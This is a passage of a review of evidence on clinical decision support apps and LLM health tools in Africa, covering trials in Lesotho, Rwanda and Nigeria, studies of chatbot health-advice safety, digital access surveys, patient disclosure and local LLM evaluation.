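*Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised villages to two kinds of care. In half the villages, community health workers (CHWs) could start, supply and adjust a pill that combines two common blood pressure drugs, in a low or a high strength. In the rest, CHWs gave lifestyle advice and referred patients to the nearest health facility. After a year, 156 of 271 patients in the treatment villages had blood pressure below 140/90, compared with 130 of 272 in the referral villages. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.52 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.29), so home treatment by CHWs probably works better than referral, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

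Much of the benefit probably came from more patients starting medicine. Among patients not taking any at the start, 88% in the treatment villages began taking it, compared with 37% in the referral villages. People in more than half of the villages had to cross a mountain or river or travel over 10 km to reach a health facility. The trial therefore compared care from a CHW with a tablet to a referral that many patients never took up, so it does not show that the CHW made better decisions than a nurse would have. Regular home visits may have helped too. Among patients who had seen their CHW or health facility about their blood pressure at least once, 60.5% in the treatment villages had it under control, compared with 45.6% in the referral villages.

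Three patients died in the treatment villages and six in the referral villages. Nine patients treated by community health workers had swollen ankles, a known side effect of one of the drugs, and recovered after switching medicine. These results are good evidence against common, serious harm, but 273 patients are too few to rule out rare harm.

The community health workers (CHWs) who gave the treatment also took the final blood pressure readings. Gerber and colleagues consider the risk of bias small because the app averaged the last two of three readings, though the CHW still typed them in. In a parallel diabetes trial, study staff measured the outcome instead. *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho* (Gerber, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 6.5% with CHW care and 7.1% with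 referral. The adjusted difference was 0.46 points in favour of CHW care, with a confidence interval from 1.14 points better to 0.22 points worse. The main analysis included only 103 of the planned 240 patients. The result is consistent with that of the blood pressure trial but can't confirm it.

### Fewer referrals in Rwanda

Rwanda's screening tool for malaria, tuberculosis, pneumonia and diarrhoea runs on the smartphones of community health workers (CHWs) as part of the national community record system. *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers-led digital integrated diseases screening* (Ngabonziza, Suleiman and colleagues) compared April to July 2024, when 600 CHWs used the tool, with the same months of 2023, when CHWs worked on paper. The share of patients referred to a health facility fell by 14 percentage points, a relative drop of 24%.

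Much of this drop came from one district, Rwamagana, where referrals fell from 79.8% to 32.5%. This suggests that something besides the tool may have changed there. In the other four districts combined, referrals fell from 55.4% to 46.6%, a relative drop of 16%.

Fewer referrals are an improvement only if the patients who stayed at home did not need referral. Ngabonziza and colleagues write that they found no evidence of adverse outcomes among these patients, but they acknowledge having no follow-up data, so they were unlikely to detect any. Under the tool's rules, CHWs refer people with tuberculosis symptoms for testing, yet CHWs managed 318 of the 431 patients flagged for tuberculosis (74%) in the community. Some may already have been on treatment, which CHWs supervise, but Ngabonziza and colleagues do not report how many.

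The tool also required digital literacy that many CHWs lacked. In a survey before the launch, 32% could not make a call on a smartphone and 25% could not open mobile applications. Afterwards, 94% agreed that the tool saved time, but 64% thought CHWs had not had enough training. CHWs also had little chance to practise. With 3,060 patients among 600 CHWs, the average CHW used the tool about five times in four months.

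### Nurses who can overrule the tool

Nurses have more clinical knowledge than CHWs, and the tools built for nurses give them more freedom to disagree. In the Rwandan antibiotic trial, a tablet tool called ePOCT+ guided nurses through the history and examination of a sick child and then proposed diagnoses and treatments, which they could accept or reject. It also called for tests that Rwandan health centres do not normally offer to children, including tests for blood oxygen and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that can help show whether an antibiotic is needed.

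*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) reports that children were prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of consultations with the algorithm, against 70.5% without it. These figures leave out the roughly 30% of consultations that nurses did not complete in the app. If all of those children received an antibiotic, the figures become 43.3% and 80.0%. Kulinkina and colleagues believe the true reduction is closer to this second estimate, which would still be large. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the same tool in Tanzania, where prescribing fell by a similar proportion. The review *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* cites a study of an earlier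 Tanzanian algorithm that found a larger reduction, with 15.4% of children receiving antibiotics against 84.3% without it.

A similar tool in Cambodia achieved much less. *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* reports a randomised trial in 30 health centres, where the tool was also combined with oxygen and C-reactive protein tests. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 56.1% of patients with the tool and 60.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the tool did not recommend an antibiotic, 45.6% of patients got one anyway. Rwandan nurses also overruled their tool, and about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were ones they had added themselves. The Rwandan result reflects the combined effect of the algorithm, tests, dashboards and mentoring, which the trial could not separate.

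A question on a screen does not guarantee that a clinician will examine the child. Observers watched 450 consultations in Tanzania for *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*. Clinicians without the tool assessed 26.3% of 14 important symptoms and signs. Those with it assessed 46.4%, which is an improvement but still less than half.

Most Rwandan children recovered equally well with or without ePOCT+. But in the first five months, 0.74% of children in the ePOCT+ centres were admitted to hospital two or more days after the consultation, compared with 0.39% in the centres without it. Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that the ePOCT+ centres already had sicker patients, because admissions did not change significantly when the comparison centres later adopted the tool. However, that result covers only consultations completed in the app. Among all children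 with follow-up, admissions at the comparison centres rose from 1.05% to 1.47% after adoption, an adjusted risk ratio of 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.73).

Some extra admissions could be a benefit, since nurses using ePOCT+ recorded a severe diagnosis that calls for referral in 12 to 13% of children, compared with under 1% in routine care. But they recommended referral for only 6.6% of children in one group of centres and 2.6% in the other, and fewer than 15% of the children they referred were admitted within a week. Any larger rollout should track late admissions and find out whether nurses who don't refer a child with a severe diagnosis disagree with it or know that the family can't reach a hospital.

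The HIV trial in Lesotho shows how a rule-based tool depends on the system around it. In *Integrating clinical decision support and mobile health for differentiated HIV service delivery*, Tschumi, Lerotholi and colleagues (2026) tested an app that advised nurses when to repeat a viral load test, which measures the amount of HIV in the blood, and what to do about a high result. Patients at the same clinics could also receive text messages, phone consultations and several months of medicine at a time. Comparison clinics used the app only for records. The adjusted odds ratio for staying in care with the virus suppressed was 1.18 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.46). The package therefore met the trial's standard for being no worse than the comparison, but was not shown to be better. Fewer patients dropped out of care (4.6% against 7.1%), but this could be due to the messages or the longer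 medicine supplies rather than the app's advice.

The steps that the app was meant to speed up did not get faster. Patients whose virus was not suppressed waited a median of 275 days for a repeat test with the decision support and 252 days without it. Across both groups, only 4 of 82 patients whose treatment had failed changed medicines. Late laboratory results were one obstacle, since only 3,028 of the 5,770 patients had all their results in the app within 31 days of the blood sample. (Tschumi and colleagues describe this as fewer than half, but their own counts make it 52%.)

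Rules also go out of date. Lesotho amended its HIV guidelines in January 2022, but the team didn't update the app's advice until December. The old threshold for acting on a result was stricter than the new one, so the delay probably did little harm. After a different change, the same delay could have given every clinic wrong advice for months. A narrow tool therefore shifts some of the skill required from users to the people who maintain its rules, and a ministry has to employ those people for as long as the tool is in use.

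### AI tools for non-specialists

There is much less evidence for AI tools aimed at the same kinds of users. The blood pressure, HIV and antibiotic trials all measured patients' health, and the Rwandan screening study measured referrals. The available accounts of three AI projects in Uganda and Nigeria include no patient outcomes, and only one reports the tool's agreement with human judgement.

AI-guided ultrasound is the closest of the three to a fixed-question tool. In one common design, the worker moves the probe along set lines across the pregnant woman's abdomen, and the software estimates the age or position of the fetus. The worker doesn't need to recognise anything on the screen, but must follow the path, repeat failed scans and know what to do with the result. Okolue gives no figures for the accuracy of the tools used in Uganda or for the health of mothers and babies. Researchers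 could establish accuracy by comparing the AI's answers with a sonographer's. To show a benefit, they would also have to follow the women, because finding a badly positioned baby helps only if the mother then gives birth somewhere with a surgeon.

Also in Uganda, a pilot in four districts used AI to help monitor illnesses with fever. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports that the system's output largely matched the judgements of village health teams, the country's CHWs. These workers are not experts, so both they and the system may be wrong when they agree. High agreement can also hide dangerous mistakes. If 950 of 1,000 people with fever have a mild illness and 50 have a dangerous one, a system that labels every case mild would agree with a perfect doctor 95% of the time but miss all 50 dangerous cases.

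The Nigerian project gives CHEWs a tool much closer to an open-ended chatbot. They call a toll-free number from a basic phone, describe the problem and hear an LLM's answer, so they don't need a smartphone or an internet connection. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) announced a study with 100 CHEWs in Kano and Oyo states and about 3,000 patient encounters. The hotline requires little digital literacy, but the CHEW still has to decide what to mention and whether to believe the answer. A spoken answer is also harder to check against a guideline than a written one.

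The study's main safeguard is a panel of medical experts who review transcripts the same day. If an answer is unsafe, an expert phones the CHEW with the correct information, and the CHEW follows a procedure for reaching the patient. This is sensible for a first trial but would be hard to continue on a large scale. If 1,000 CHEWs each called five times a day and each transcript took three minutes to read, the review would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 doctors working full time. A permanent service would have to review only a sample, and some patients would then act on bad advice before anyone noticed.

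### Adding a warning to open-ended advice

Another option is to leave the AI's advice open-ended but warn the user when it may be wrong. The Lahore trial of warning cues tested this in 2026 with 72 trained physicians who had access to advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Those who also saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. This gain can't be compared directly with the 14-point loss in the planted-error trial, which used a different group of physicians.

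The cues drew on an accuracy rating for ChatGPT's advice from three other AI models. The simplest way to combine such ratings is to ask each model how likely the advice is to be correct and take the average. With invented numbers, three wrong recommendations might be rated like this:

| Who notices the error | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 20% | 35% | 30% | 28% |
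| One model | 20% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| No model | 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% |

The rating works well in the first row. In the second, averaging weakens the one useful objection, so a designer might do better to show the lowest rating or the disagreement. In the third, the rating makes matters worse by giving the physician a reason to trust bad advice. Models trained on similar texts may well make the same mistakes, particularly about medicines and guidelines specific to one African country. Local clinicians would have to test the rating on local errors before a clinic relied on it.

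False warnings also matter more in a clinic than in an experiment. A cue might flag 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. If half of all recommendations are wrong, about nine in ten warnings are justified. If only 4% are wrong, roughly the share of unsafe red alerts at Penda, 1,000 recommendations produce 32 justified warnings and 96 false ones. With three in four warnings false, alert fatigue would be likely.

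A physician who sees a warning can also reconsider the case, but a CHW may be no better at diagnosing the patient than the AI is. For CHWs, a low rating should therefore lead to a specific step, such as phoning a nurse or referring the patient, and someone has to be available to answer.

### Cases outside the rules and devices that fail

The Lesotho blood pressure app used the same two drugs and the same target for every patient. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that people with diabetes or kidney disease would have benefited from a different type of drug, which the community health workers could not prescribe. The app recommended referral for alarm symptoms, side effects, possible reasons not to take the pill, or blood pressure that stayed high on the stronger dose. After a year, 30 of the 220 patients in care in the treatment villages were attending a health facility, half of them by choice.

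Rules like these catch only the problems they were written to detect. If a woman being treated for high blood pressure has been losing weight and coughing for a month, the app may give sound advice about her blood pressure while her tuberculosis goes untreated. The CHW has to notice the symptoms that the visit does not cover. The trial's protocol let CHWs ask study staff or facility nurses for help, and any programme that copies the app needs to provide the same support.

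Rwandan CHWs seem to have been more cautious when a patient did not fit any of the four diseases. They referred 54% of the patients under general assessment, who made up just over half of the total, compared with 34% of those flagged for one of the four diseases. Referring when in doubt is a good rule for a worker with little training, provided that the health centre is open, within reach and stocked with medicines.

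Equipment also causes problems. In the Lesotho pilot, community health workers (CHWs) from the more rural district worried about having no electricity to charge their tablets. The Lesotho app and both Rwandan tools work offline, but Rwandan CHWs need a connection to register a household, and 35% reported connectivity problems. In the antibiotic trial, power and IT faults stopped enrolment on only 53 of 6,556 working days, compared with 204 days when no nurse trained on the app was present. The trial provided IT support, so a ministry without it should expect more failures.

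When a tablet computer breaks, a nurse can still treat a child, although probably with more antibiotics. A community health worker (CHW) who relies on an app to prescribe can't safely do so without it, but a patient whose blood pressure pills suddenly run out may also be harmed. A programme could let CHWs use a paper record to renew an unchanged dose for a month, but forbid them to start or increase a medicine until the tablet works again. It could also give them a printed list of danger signs that require referral.

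## What patients and the public need to know

A patient who asks ChatGPT about a fever at home needs to know more than a patient whose clinical officer uses AI Consult. An LLM influences the advice in both cases, but the officer can catch an error before it reaches the patient, while the patient at home may be the only person who sees the answer.

### When the clinician uses the AI

Penda's patients can improve the information the tool uses, even though they don't see its alerts and few could judge them if they did. A woman who mentions that she is pregnant, or that a pharmacy sold her tablets yesterday, may give the officer and the LLM a fact they would otherwise lack. She can also ask whether the officer agrees with the computer's advice. Before she leaves, she needs to know which symptoms mean she should come back, and how soon.

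Almost none of what patients need to know depends on understanding AI, and it would be just as useful in a clinic with paper records. Patients in the two groups of the Kenyan trial were equally satisfied with their care, so a clinic can't rely on them to notice what an AI tool is doing.

### When the patient asks a chatbot

Conversations with chatbots are private, so researchers rarely see the answers patients get. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 users in Nigeria, India, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, covering December 2022 to February 2026. The Nigerian histories contained 2,976 conversations about health, about half of them requests for general information. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, rated the answers from 1 (most dangerous) to 7. Each conversation's score was that of its worst answer, and a score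 of 3 or below counted as high-risk.

By this measure, 20.6% of the Nigerian conversations were high-risk, and 51.6% of the Nigerians who asked about health had at least one such conversation. The ratings only estimate risk. Nobody knows what the users did next or whether anyone came to harm. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations from the four countries and found a specific fault in each, but knew that Gemini had already flagged them. The participants were online crowdworkers, who are probably more used to computers than most Nigerians.

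In Nigeria, 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. Women asked more often about a child or another dependent (11% against 1%), but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every one of those conversations was high-risk, about 19% of women's other conversations would be too. The other three countries had no clear gap between the sexes, so a few heavy users with unusual questions may account for part of the gap in Nigeria.

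The faults also differed between countries. Of the 36 high-risk Nigerian conversations that the researcher read, 19 contained wrong or harmful advice, 11 recommended a harmful treatment or an unsafe dose, and only seven failed to refer the user to a professional (some had more than one fault). In India, failure to refer was the most common problem. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people in Nigeria need to be told not only to "always see a doctor" but also to check any medicine and dose with a nurse or pharmacist before taking it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite an earlier simulated-patient study by Si and colleagues in which ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials. The diagnosis was correct in 16 of those 23, and a user who recognises this may trust the prescription too.

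Advice that is safe for one person can be dangerous for another. The researchers had Gemini rate 566 of the Nigerian conversations again, this time with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, and the share rated high-risk rose from 38.3% to 51.8%. ChatGPT could not always see those earlier conversations. Still, in the high-risk cases that the researchers examined, the user had usually mentioned an ulcer, an operation or suicidal thoughts somewhere, and ChatGPT answered without a suitable warning. It makes sense to repeat such facts in the question and ask directly whether the advice is safe given them, though the study did not test whether this helps.

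The high-risk rate rose with each newer main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in Nigeria and India with GPT-5.2. Longer conversations may explain some of the rise, because each conversation is scored by its worst answer. If each answer has a 5% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with four answers has a 19% chance of containing at least one, and a conversation with eight has a 34% chance. The rise is therefore weak evidence that individual answers got worse, but users are still more likely to get a high-risk answer in a longer conversation.

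Whether a patient should ask a chatbot depends on what other help is available. AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports a British-led study in which people who used chatbots made no better health decisions than people who used more traditional methods. Saad and Yudkin (2026), in *Access before literacy*, argue that where no clinician is within reach, the alternative to AI is no help, so even an imperfect answer may be an improvement. They have a point, but most villages have a drug seller, a CHW or a neighbour experienced in raising children, and researchers have not compared chatbots with any of these. Saad and Yudkin also note that a review of 27 studies of people seeking health information from AI included only one from Africa, a survey of Nigerian university students.

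Chatbots with a narrower purpose can have more safeguards, but people will still ask them about other problems. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a WhatsApp service from South Africa's hearX Foundation that answers teachers, parents and CHWs in isiZulu, English and Afrikaans about children's hearing. In one test conversation, a simulated parent reports signs of meningitis in a child who has had an ear infection. A parent in that position, even one who has never heard of a language model, needs to know that a child who has convulsions, can't drink or is hard to wake must go to a clinic at once, whatever a chatbot advises.

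### Who is online and who has heard of AI

Direct use of chatbots is still out of reach for many Africans. Afrobarometer, an African survey network, interviewed 53,444 adults in 39 countries between late 2021 and mid-2023. van Wyk-Khosa, Ndumbu and Krönke (2025), in *Africa’s digital divide is closing*, report that 82% owned a mobile phone but only 47% owned a smartphone:

| Group | Owned a smartphone |
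|---|---|
| Men | 51% |
| Women | 43% |
| Urban residents | 64% |
| Rural residents | 32% |
| Post-secondary education | 85% |
| Secondary education | 58% |
| Primary education | 27% |
| No formal schooling | 17% |

The gap by education is much wider than the gap by sex. A smartphone-only health campaign could reach people with post-secondary education at five times the rate of people who never went to school.

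In the same survey, 46% of adults never used the internet. *Measuring digital development* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports lower internet use, with 36% of Africans online that year. Much of the difference comes from their methods. Afrobarometer surveyed adults and gave every country equal weight, so Seychelles counted as much as Ethiopia, while ITU weights countries by population, includes children and places North Africa in a separate region. The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population* gives ITU's figures by sex, with 40% of men and 31% of women online. City dwellers were 2.6 times as likely to be online as rural people.

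Lack of network coverage is no longer the main obstacle to getting online. According to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*, a 2026 index from the mobile operators' association found that mobile broadband covered 92% of the population, but only 28% used it on their own device. The reasons included the cost of handsets and a lack of digital skills. The latest estimates from ITU (2026), released in November, put internet use at 32% in low-income countries and 93% in high-income ones.

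Data on digital skills are much poorer than data on access. Only eight countries have given ITU data on overall digital skills, and the share of internet users with at least basic skills ranged from 16% to 74%. ITU also sets a low bar for basic "information and data literacy". People meet it if they did any one of several things in the past three months, such as checking whether information was reliable or looking for health information. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and believes the answer without checking it would therefore qualify.

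Many people don't know what AI is. The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025) describes a survey of more than 3,000 people in which 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little. Only 4% had learned about it through formal education. South Africa is one of the better-connected countries on the continent, so awareness is probably lower in many others. Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* (2026) reports a telephone survey in seven countries, which found that awareness of digital safety remained low even though 84% of adults with access to online content used it at least a few times a week.

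### What experts and the public told researchers

*Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google researchers, examined views on AI in African healthcare. It drew on interviews of up to two hours each with 50 experts in health, policy and AI, and on a November 2023 survey of 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa.

About three-quarters of the members of the public surveyed said they would probably trust a health intervention that used AI, and 98% saw some benefit for their country. But 47% were at least moderately concerned, mostly about job losses and people's lack of knowledge of the technology, and 66% thought AI would empower rich countries at Africa's expense. If a tool was less accurate for one group of people, 33% would still use it, 31% would refuse, and 35% said it would depend.

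The experts expressed more mistrust, which they attributed to colonial history, opaque technology and the fear that foreign organisations would exploit African data. When asked what would earn trust, they called for community involvement from the start, when the problem is being defined, evidence from developers that a tool works, and clear rules on who owns the data. They also wanted long-term commitments instead of pilot projects that end after a year.

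Asiedu and colleagues reasonably conclude that policymakers should not assume the public shares the experts' worries, but their sample can't show what the wider public thinks. Respondents answered online and had to have finished secondary school, read complex English "very well" and already know something about AI, which excluded people such as Rwandan farmers who speak only Kinyarwanda.

The survey also does not show that respondents' trust was well placed. When shown a chatbot's answer to a health question, 61% called it fully accurate, but the researchers had not planted any errors to test whether respondents would notice them. Only 5–8% of responses about what to do next were to look for information elsewhere, which the researchers read as a sign of high trust. However, the most common choice was to follow the chatbot's recommendation to see a health worker, which is also the best way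 to check its advice.

Ministries should be careful about how they seek trust, because a foreign company could reduce privacy concerns just by giving its product a local name. In one experiment, researchers described the same data-collection project to everyone but randomly told some people that an international organisation ran it and others that a local one did. Of those told it was international, 56% had high privacy concerns, compared with 46% of those told it was local.

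### Reaching people by radio, home visit and patient group

*Health chatbots can be useful, but they should not substitute a doctor*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, warns readers about inaccurate advice from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. An article in English reaches people who are likely to use such a service, but it misses a mother who hears a chatbot's advice from her nephew. Radio can reach her in her own language. A phone-in programme could play a chatbot's wrong answer about a child's medicine and have a local nurse explain the error. Listeners may remember this better than a general warning.

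Language is a problem for the chatbots as well as for the campaigns. allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa* summarises a study which found that most such chatbots work in only a few languages, mainly English and French. Making a model reliable in Hausa or Luo is harder than translating a leaflet, and African institutions would have to test how reliable it is. A campaign in Hausa should therefore warn listeners if the chatbots they use are less reliable in Hausa than in English.

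Community health workers (CHWs) can visit people at home to explain how to use AI safely. Kenya has about one CHW for every 540 people. If each household has four members, a CHW would need about 11 hours to spend five minutes with every household. In Nigeria, where each CHW would have to cover about 1,800 people, it would take about 38 hours. This is feasible as a one-off, provided the CHWs know what to teach. Last Mile Health, a non-profit that supports CHWs, cites a survey of more than 200 of them in 12 countries. Four in five already used AI tools in their daily work, half had received little or no training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question the AI. CHWs therefore need practice with faulty AI answers before they advise their neighbours.

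Patient groups suit people who will have questions about the same condition for years. Members of a diabetes group, for example, could meet with a nurse once a month to go through answers they got from a chatbot. The nurse would learn what patients are asking, and several people would learn from each mistake.

A community advisory board, made up of people the clinic or study serves, comments on an AI tool before it arrives and relays complaints afterwards. The experts in the *Nteasee* study warned against token involvement of local partners. A board's involvement is more than token if it sees the clinic's error reports, can require an answer from the manager and includes people who don't own a phone.

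### Do lessons improve people's judgement?

No published trial seems to have tested whether any of these methods helps Africans judge AI health advice. In the closest study, from Australia, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, gave ChatGPT users without a university education a short lesson about asking it health questions. Those who saw an animation were less willing to use ChatGPT in higher-risk situations than those who saw a set of images. Their average willingness was 2.42 out of 5, compared with 2.69. The trial measured what people intended to ask, not whether they could spot a bad answer. Reluctance to ask ChatGPT is also less useful where people cannot see a doctor instead.

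Trials of teaching people to assess health claims in general offer evidence by analogy. In Uganda, the Informed Health Choices project taught people, for example, that treatments can do harm and that one person's recovery does not prove that a remedy works. It was tested in two randomised trials, both from 2017. In a trial with more than 10,000 children in 120 primary schools, 69% of those who had the lessons passed a test of judging treatment claims, compared with 27% of the others. In the trial with parents, 71% of those who listened to the project's podcast passed, compared with 38% of the others. A year later, the children who had the lessons had kept much of their lead, but the gap among parents had narrowed to 47% against 40%.

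The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes two similar studies from elsewhere. In a randomised trial of 250 American parents, a story-based podcast improved critical thinking about health claims. In the other study, 483 WhatsApp users were better at identifying health misinformation after watching an educational video.

The Ugandan lessons probably apply to AI better than the WhatsApp video does. The video partly taught people to check links and look for the label on forwarded messages, and a chatbot's answer may have neither. A parent who has learned to ask for evidence that a treatment works can ask a chatbot, a healer or a pharmacist for it. But a parent can't use a general principle to tell that a dose is ten times too high, and needs someone to check it with.

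Researchers could easily test a radio series on AI. They could broadcast it in some districts first, then play people in all the districts a mix of good and bad chatbot answers in their own language and ask what they would do next. Because the Ugandan parents so quickly lost some of what they had learned, the researchers should test people again after a year, and a ministry should plan to repeat the broadcasts.

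### Consent, disclosure and complaint

People in a research study have to consent to it, as participants in the Kenyan trial did. In routine care, a clinic can't hold a long consent discussion about every piece of software it uses, but it can tell patients about the software. A clinical officer could say something like this in half a minute: "A computer program reads my notes and gives me suggestions. It can be wrong, and I make the decision. We don't send it your name. You can ask me not to use it, and you will still be treated. If you get worse or think we made a mistake, call this number."

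Every sentence in that notice requires the clinic to do something. AI Consult runs automatically, and the EMR turns it on or off by login, so a patient's refusal has no effect unless the clinic can switch the tool off for one visit or offer an officer who works without it. If testing has shown that a tool works less well for some patients, such as newborns, the notice should include that, since two-thirds of the *Nteasee* respondents would refuse such a tool or want to know more.

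The officer should give the notice aloud, in the language the patient uses for the rest of the visit, and ask the patient to repeat the main points. A poster in English doesn't inform patients who can't read it, even if it satisfies an inspector. "A computer program that makes suggestions" is better than "artificial intelligence", which may mean nothing to many patients.

Disclosure is harder when the patient cannot see the AI being used. In Ethiopia, CHWs with a difficult case can phone HEP Assist, a call centre where clinical supervisors consult an AI tool based on the health ministry's protocols. Last Mile Health, which built it with the ministry, reports more than 6,700 consultations by March 2026. A mother who watches the CHW make the call would reasonably assume the advice comes only from a person. The CHW can tell her in one sentence that the supervisor also uses a computer program.

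People who use a chatbot on their own get no such notice, so a campaign has to explain the privacy risk. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which examines about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations for such risks, cites research showing that women often share detailed information about their reproductive health. Users should leave out their full name and identity number, which a chatbot doesn't need to answer their questions. On a shared phone, the more immediate danger is that a husband or an employer will read old questions about contraception or HIV, so people also need to know how to delete a conversation.

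A clinic should give every patient a toll-free number and the name of a person to contact with complaints. About a third of Africans aged 10 and over don't own a mobile phone, according to ITU's 2025 figures, so patients should also be able to complain through a community health worker or patient group. They should not have to allege that AI was involved. Someone who received the wrong tablets usually can't know what was on the officer's screen, so whoever handles the complaint has to look it up and enter the case in the clinic's incident reports. The clinic should then tell the patient what it found.

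Patients who get a bad answer from a general-purpose chatbot often have nobody local to call. They can report it to the company, but that does not treat the illness or warn the neighbours. A national health hotline could both advise these patients and record their reports. If twenty callers in a month described the same wrong malaria dose, the ministry could broadcast a correction on the radio that week.

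### Does teaching patients let institutions off the hook?

Critics of awareness campaigns fear that institutions will use them to shift responsibility onto patients. Once a ministry has warned the public that chatbots make mistakes, it can blame patients who are later harmed for ignoring the warning. The worry is greatest for people with little schooling, who are the hardest to reach with a campaign and the least able to check an answer. Saad and Yudkin similarly argue that training in how to use AI depends on contact with a health system, so it may miss the people who most need protection. They want developers to build safety into the tool through plain language, signs of uncertainty, local guidelines and automatic referral for dangerous symptoms.

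As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 people are about to receive an unsafe answer from a health chatbot. If a radio campaign reaches 40% of them and a third of those check the answer before acting on it, the campaign protects about 130 people. A change to the chatbot that prevents half of the unsafe answers protects 500, including people the campaign doesn't reach. Doing both protects about 570. A campaign is a poor substitute for a safer chatbot, but it adds some protection, and an African ministry can start one without waiting for a foreign company to redesign its product.

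A campaign should ask people to do only what they can reasonably do. Parents can learn the danger signs in a sick child and show a nurse the name of a medicine before buying it, but they can't be expected to check a dosing table for errors. Nor can a patient in a clinic supervise software that only the clinician sees. Telling patients that a tool can be wrong doesn't mean they have accepted the harm its errors cause. The clinic chose the tool and can switch it off, so it should still have to investigate any harm and put it right.

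## African institutions that test AI health tools

Research institutes can test an AI tool on local cases before anyone relies on it, and so find many errors that a clinic investigating complaints would discover only after they had reached patients. African institutions have now tried most kinds of testing on LLMs, usually with foreign partners and funding.

### From written questions to routine use

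Local testing can proceed in five steps:

| Step | What happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local questions | The AI answers questions from local health workers, and doctors score the answers | Whether it copes with a real consultation |
| Local language | The AI answers in the language health workers speak | Whether it understands speech in a noisy room |
| Silent trial | The AI runs on real consultations, but nobody giving care sees its output | How health workers respond to its advice |
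| Live trial | Some health workers use the tool and others work without it | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |
| Monitoring | Reviewers check samples of output in routine use | Whether patients would do better without the tool |

The order protects patients, because researchers can drop a tool that fails on written questions before it comes near a clinic.

LLM developers often report scores on questions from the American medical licensing exam, but the right answer can depend on where the patient lives. A fever calls for a malaria test in a child in western Kenya, but not in a child in Ohio who has never travelled. AfriMed-QA is a large collection of African medical multiple-choice questions in English. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, call it the first of its kind and report that LLMs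 performed differently on its questions than on American ones. They think differences in diseases, symptoms and health facilities probably explain part of this.

A multiple-choice test also shows the AI the right answer among the options, which does not happen when a community health worker (CHW) asks it for advice. Rutunda and colleagues therefore collected open questions from CHWs.

### Five thousand questions from Rwanda

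In December 2024, 101 community health workers from four Rwandan districts attended one-day workshops where they learned to describe a case by giving the patient's symptoms and background, their own assessment, what they had done and their question. Over the next three weeks they recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda on a phone app. Nurses rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, badly structured or too incomplete to answer, leaving 5,609. Malaria was the most common named topic.

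Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the questions as if a community health worker had phoned them for advice. Five LLMs answered the same questions. Six senior doctors then scored the answers to a random sample of the questions (506 in the final analysis) on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, risk of harm and fit with local conditions.

All five LLMs scored higher than the local clinicians. On the questions in English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 4.53. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The weakest model, Meditron-70B, scored 3.99.

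The LLMs may have scored higher partly because their answers were longer. Rutunda and colleagues note that the evaluators seemed to favour the LLMs' full, structured answers over the clinicians' brief ones. The general practitioners did well at leaving out irrelevant material (4.02) but poorly at including everything important (3.38). They also earned a fixed fee of $5.43 per answer, which gave them an incentive to answer quickly. A doctor on the phone might say less at first and then ask the CHW a question, but the study allowed only one question and one answer.

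The nurses also made the test easier by screening out about one question in five, since a tool in everyday use would receive those questions too. An LLM that confidently answers an incomplete question could do more harm than a doctor who asks for the missing detail, such as the child's age.

### How much is lost in Kinyarwanda

The evaluators scored 105 of the questions in Kinyarwanda. Meditron-70B produced no usable answers in the language. The four LLMs that could answer in it averaged 0.15 points lower than in English but still scored above the clinicians.

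An average fall of 0.15 points could mean that every answer was slightly worse, or that 19 answers in 20 were just as good and the twentieth lost three points, which would be much more dangerous. An institute has to report how many answers were unsafe in each language, as well as the average, to distinguish between these cases.

Human linguists had also corrected every transcript before it was given to the LLMs, which nobody would do during a home visit. They corrected the English translations too. The first translation program came from Digital Umuganda, a Kigali company that builds AI for African languages, and the linguists had to edit 79% of its output. When the team switched to GPT-4o, they edited only about 4%. A voice tool without human correction would probably lose more than 0.15 points, and the loss would depend heavily on the speech and translation software.

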